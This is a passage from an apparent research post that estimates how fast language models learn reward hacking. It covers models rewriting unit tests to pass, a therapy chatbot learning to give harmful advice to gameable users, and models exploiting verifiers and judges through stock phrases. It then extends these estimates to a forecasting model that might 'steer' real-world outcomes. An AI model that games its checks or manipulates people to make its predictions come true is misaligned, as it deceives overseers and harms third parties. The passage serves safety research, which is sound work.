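A second experiment trained three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. All three models learned to cheat most slowly at 5%, which was 100 cheats. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of cheats affected only the speed, and cheating reached about 80% in every condition. At 5%, cheating leveled off at about 19% in Qwen2.5-3B and about 40% in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, compared with 45% to 52% at the higher shares.

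Llama-3.2-3B cheated far more after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples that included 100 cheats than after fine-tuning on 15,599 that included about 190. The two runs also differed in how much honest practice the model got, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that the share of cheats in the fine-tuning data matters more than their number. According to the post on the therapy chatbot, the number of gameable users matters more than their share. Both claims can be true, because the fine-tuning data affect how often a model tries the exploit, while the mix of users determines how often the exploit works.

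### A check on the two-action model

The puzzle runs also provide a rough check on η, the strength with which one rollout changes the odds of similar behavior, which the earlier calculation assumed to be 0.25. Suppose a fine-tuned model starts by cheating in 1.2% of its rollouts and cheating raises its average reward by 0.5. The formula predicts that it will cheat half the time after about 730 rollouts, which would be three training steps if each batch contained 32 puzzles.

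Cheating seems to have taken much longer than that to learn. If a model was cheating half the time by step 100, after 25,600 rollouts, η was about 0.007, or 35 times smaller than assumed. If that model's starting rate was only 0.1%, η was about 0.08, or three times smaller. With these values, the learner in the earlier forecasting example would need between 320,000 and 3.5 million influenceable rollouts to steer half the time, instead of 101,000. The range is wide because the exact starting rate is unknown. A forecasting run with a different learning rate would also have a different η. Still, the earlier example probably made steering look too easy to learn.

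### Few opportunities or few attempts

The two experiments differ in what is rare. In the therapy app, few episodes are exploitable, so ρ is low. In the number puzzle, the model can rewrite the test in every episode, so ρ is 100%, but π0 is low because the model rarely tries at first.

| Setting | ρ | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | As low as 2% | Almost zero for openly harmful advice |
| Number puzzle | 100% | Almost zero, even after fine-tuning on cheats |
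| Sealed live forecasts | 0–0.01%, as assumed earlier | Unknown; 0.1% in the examples |
| Published live forecasts | 0.02–4%, as assumed earlier | Unknown; 0.1% in the examples |

In forecasting, opportunities to influence the outcome and attempts to use them can both be rare, and the count N·ρ·π multiplies the two rates. At the lowest share of gameable users, 38 of 1,920 conversations offered an opportunity. In the puzzle, if a model cheated in 1.2% of its rollouts, about three of the 256 rollouts in each step would contain a cheat, all in exploitable episodes. A forecasting run with ρ = 2% and π0 = 1.2% would have about one steering rollout in an influenceable episode for every 4,200 rollouts.

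The therapy chatbot also had an advantage that this count leaves out. It could learn the exploit gradually, without first having to find the complete exploit by chance. An answer slightly more supportive than the others could get a better rating, and the next iteration could build on it. Williams and colleagues saw evidence of this when they used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Most of the remaining therapy conversations were harmless, but the chatbot still learned to give harmful advice. The post suggests that it extrapolated from small differences between mostly harmless answers.

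Rewriting a test has no such intermediate steps, because an edit that almost makes the test pass still leaves it failing. Steering could resemble either case. A model can make a forecast's explanation gradually more persuasive, but it either sends an email to a company's press office or doesn't.

Most of the later experiments vary the starting rate or the training procedure. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems with a loophole in every prompt, so ρ was again 100%. They measured when at least half of the rollouts exploited the loophole. Models that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach this point, and the timing also differed between repeated runs with the same settings. Models reached it sooner with more rollouts per prompt, probably because a rare cheat was more likely to occur and be rewarded.

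The order of the problems also affected when cheating took over. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose four orderings that it predicted would delay cheating. In real training, cheating took over later with these orderings than with four standard ones, by 96.6% on average. Starting with easy problems tended to speed it up, possibly because the hard problems left for later produced few correct solutions to compete with the cheats. So even a developer who could measure π0 couldn't predict from it alone how soon a model will learn to steer.

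When an exploit is already common, training can make it nearly universal very quickly. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model exploited flaws in an automated checker in 56.2% of cases before GRPO and 97.8% afterwards, averaged over five runs. Each run sampled only 320 responses, about 180 of which would have been exploits at the starting rate.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) comes closest to varying both kinds of rarity. It tests language-model judges that mistakenly accept certain stock phrases, such as "Thought process:", as correct answers. Each judge accepts a given phrase on only some problems, and the share it accepts acts like ρ. The researchers control the starting rate by putting each of 14 types of exploit into 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples. They estimate how many rewarded exploits of each type to expect among the 256 responses in a training step. For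 example, if a model used a phrase in 0.3% of its responses and the judge accepted it half the time, the expected number would be about 0.4 per step.

A sample of 4,000 responses, about 5% of a full run, was enough to identify every type of exploit that could win. Before training, the developer of a forecasting model could likewise search a sample of rollouts for steering. But the 14 types together made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, so exploits as a whole were not rare. If 0.1% of forecasting rollouts contained steering, a sample of 4,000 would include only about four attempts, and recognizing them would be harder than searching for a known phrase.

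Fine-tuning could also raise the starting rate of steering in forecasting, though less efficiently than it raised the rate of cheating in the puzzle. In the puzzle, filtering by test results keeps every successful cheat, because a successful cheat always passes the test. In forecasting, a developer might fine-tune a model on confident Yes forecasts that came true. If steering raises the chance of a Yes from 60% to 65%, this filter keeps 65% of steering rollouts and 60% of the others. A steering rate of 0.1% before the filter would rise only to about 0.108% in the fine-tuning data.

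A model might also learn to exploit rewards on other tasks and then try to do so when forecasting. After training on the number puzzle, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated in 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 4% before. It cheated by writing code that gave the expected results only for those tests, not by rewriting the tests. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit rewards. In forecasting, this tendency could raise π0 but not ρ.

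### How forecasting changes the number of samples

Steering changes a forecast's reward much less than these exploits change theirs, so learning it takes many more samples. In the puzzle, a successful cheat raises the reward from 0 to 1, and whether the rewritten test passes doesn't depend on luck. If the other seven rollouts in the group fail, the cheat's advantage is +2.65 after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In the earlier forecasting example, an effect of 5 percentage points raises the reward by only 0.04 on average, and it takes about 400 steering samples to distinguish that gain from luck. An effect of 50 points would take only four.

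Feedback is also slower in live forecasting. Questions can take days or months to resolve, whereas the test runs as soon as the model has answered and the therapy user rates the answer immediately. Delay alone doesn't change the number of rollouts needed, but it does if the developer saves time by collecting many rollouts before each update. Most of those rollouts then come from an outdated model that steers less often, so steering spreads more slowly and the run needs more rollouts.

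Rewards that depend on a long series of actions can increase the number further. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns and did not find significantly more harm than in conversations of one or two turns, which they attribute to unstable training. A forecasting agent that sends a message early in a long rollout could face a similar problem, even if the question resolves the next day.

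A model needs fewer samples to learn an exploit when it can see relevant cues, but forecasting questions contain only some of those cues. The therapy chatbot could read in a profile how a user would react. The puzzle prompt contained the test and the rule that the model would be rewarded only if the test passed. A forecasting model can tell from the wording that a question is about what someone will say, but usually not whether its forecast will reach the speaker.

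Suppose the forecast reaches the speaker on 5% of such questions and steering then raises the chance of a Yes by 5 percentage points. Averaged over all questions with the cue, the effect is 0.25 points. Distinguishing an effect of that size from luck takes 160,000 samples, compared with 400 for a 5-point effect. If the agent could see that a message had been read, or that the speaker had replied, the number could fall toward 400.

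Each conversation in the therapy app gets its own rating, and each rollout on a puzzle gets its own test result, even though eight rollouts share the same numbers, so when one cheats, the others don't benefit. Forecasts on a live question share one outcome, so when one influences it, the others can benefit too. In the earlier example with four forecasts, this reduced the gain from 0.04 to 0.0225, so steering would need about 1.8 times as many samples to spread. The number of samples needed to rise above luck stays at 400, because comparing rollouts within the group shrinks the effect of luck by the same factor.
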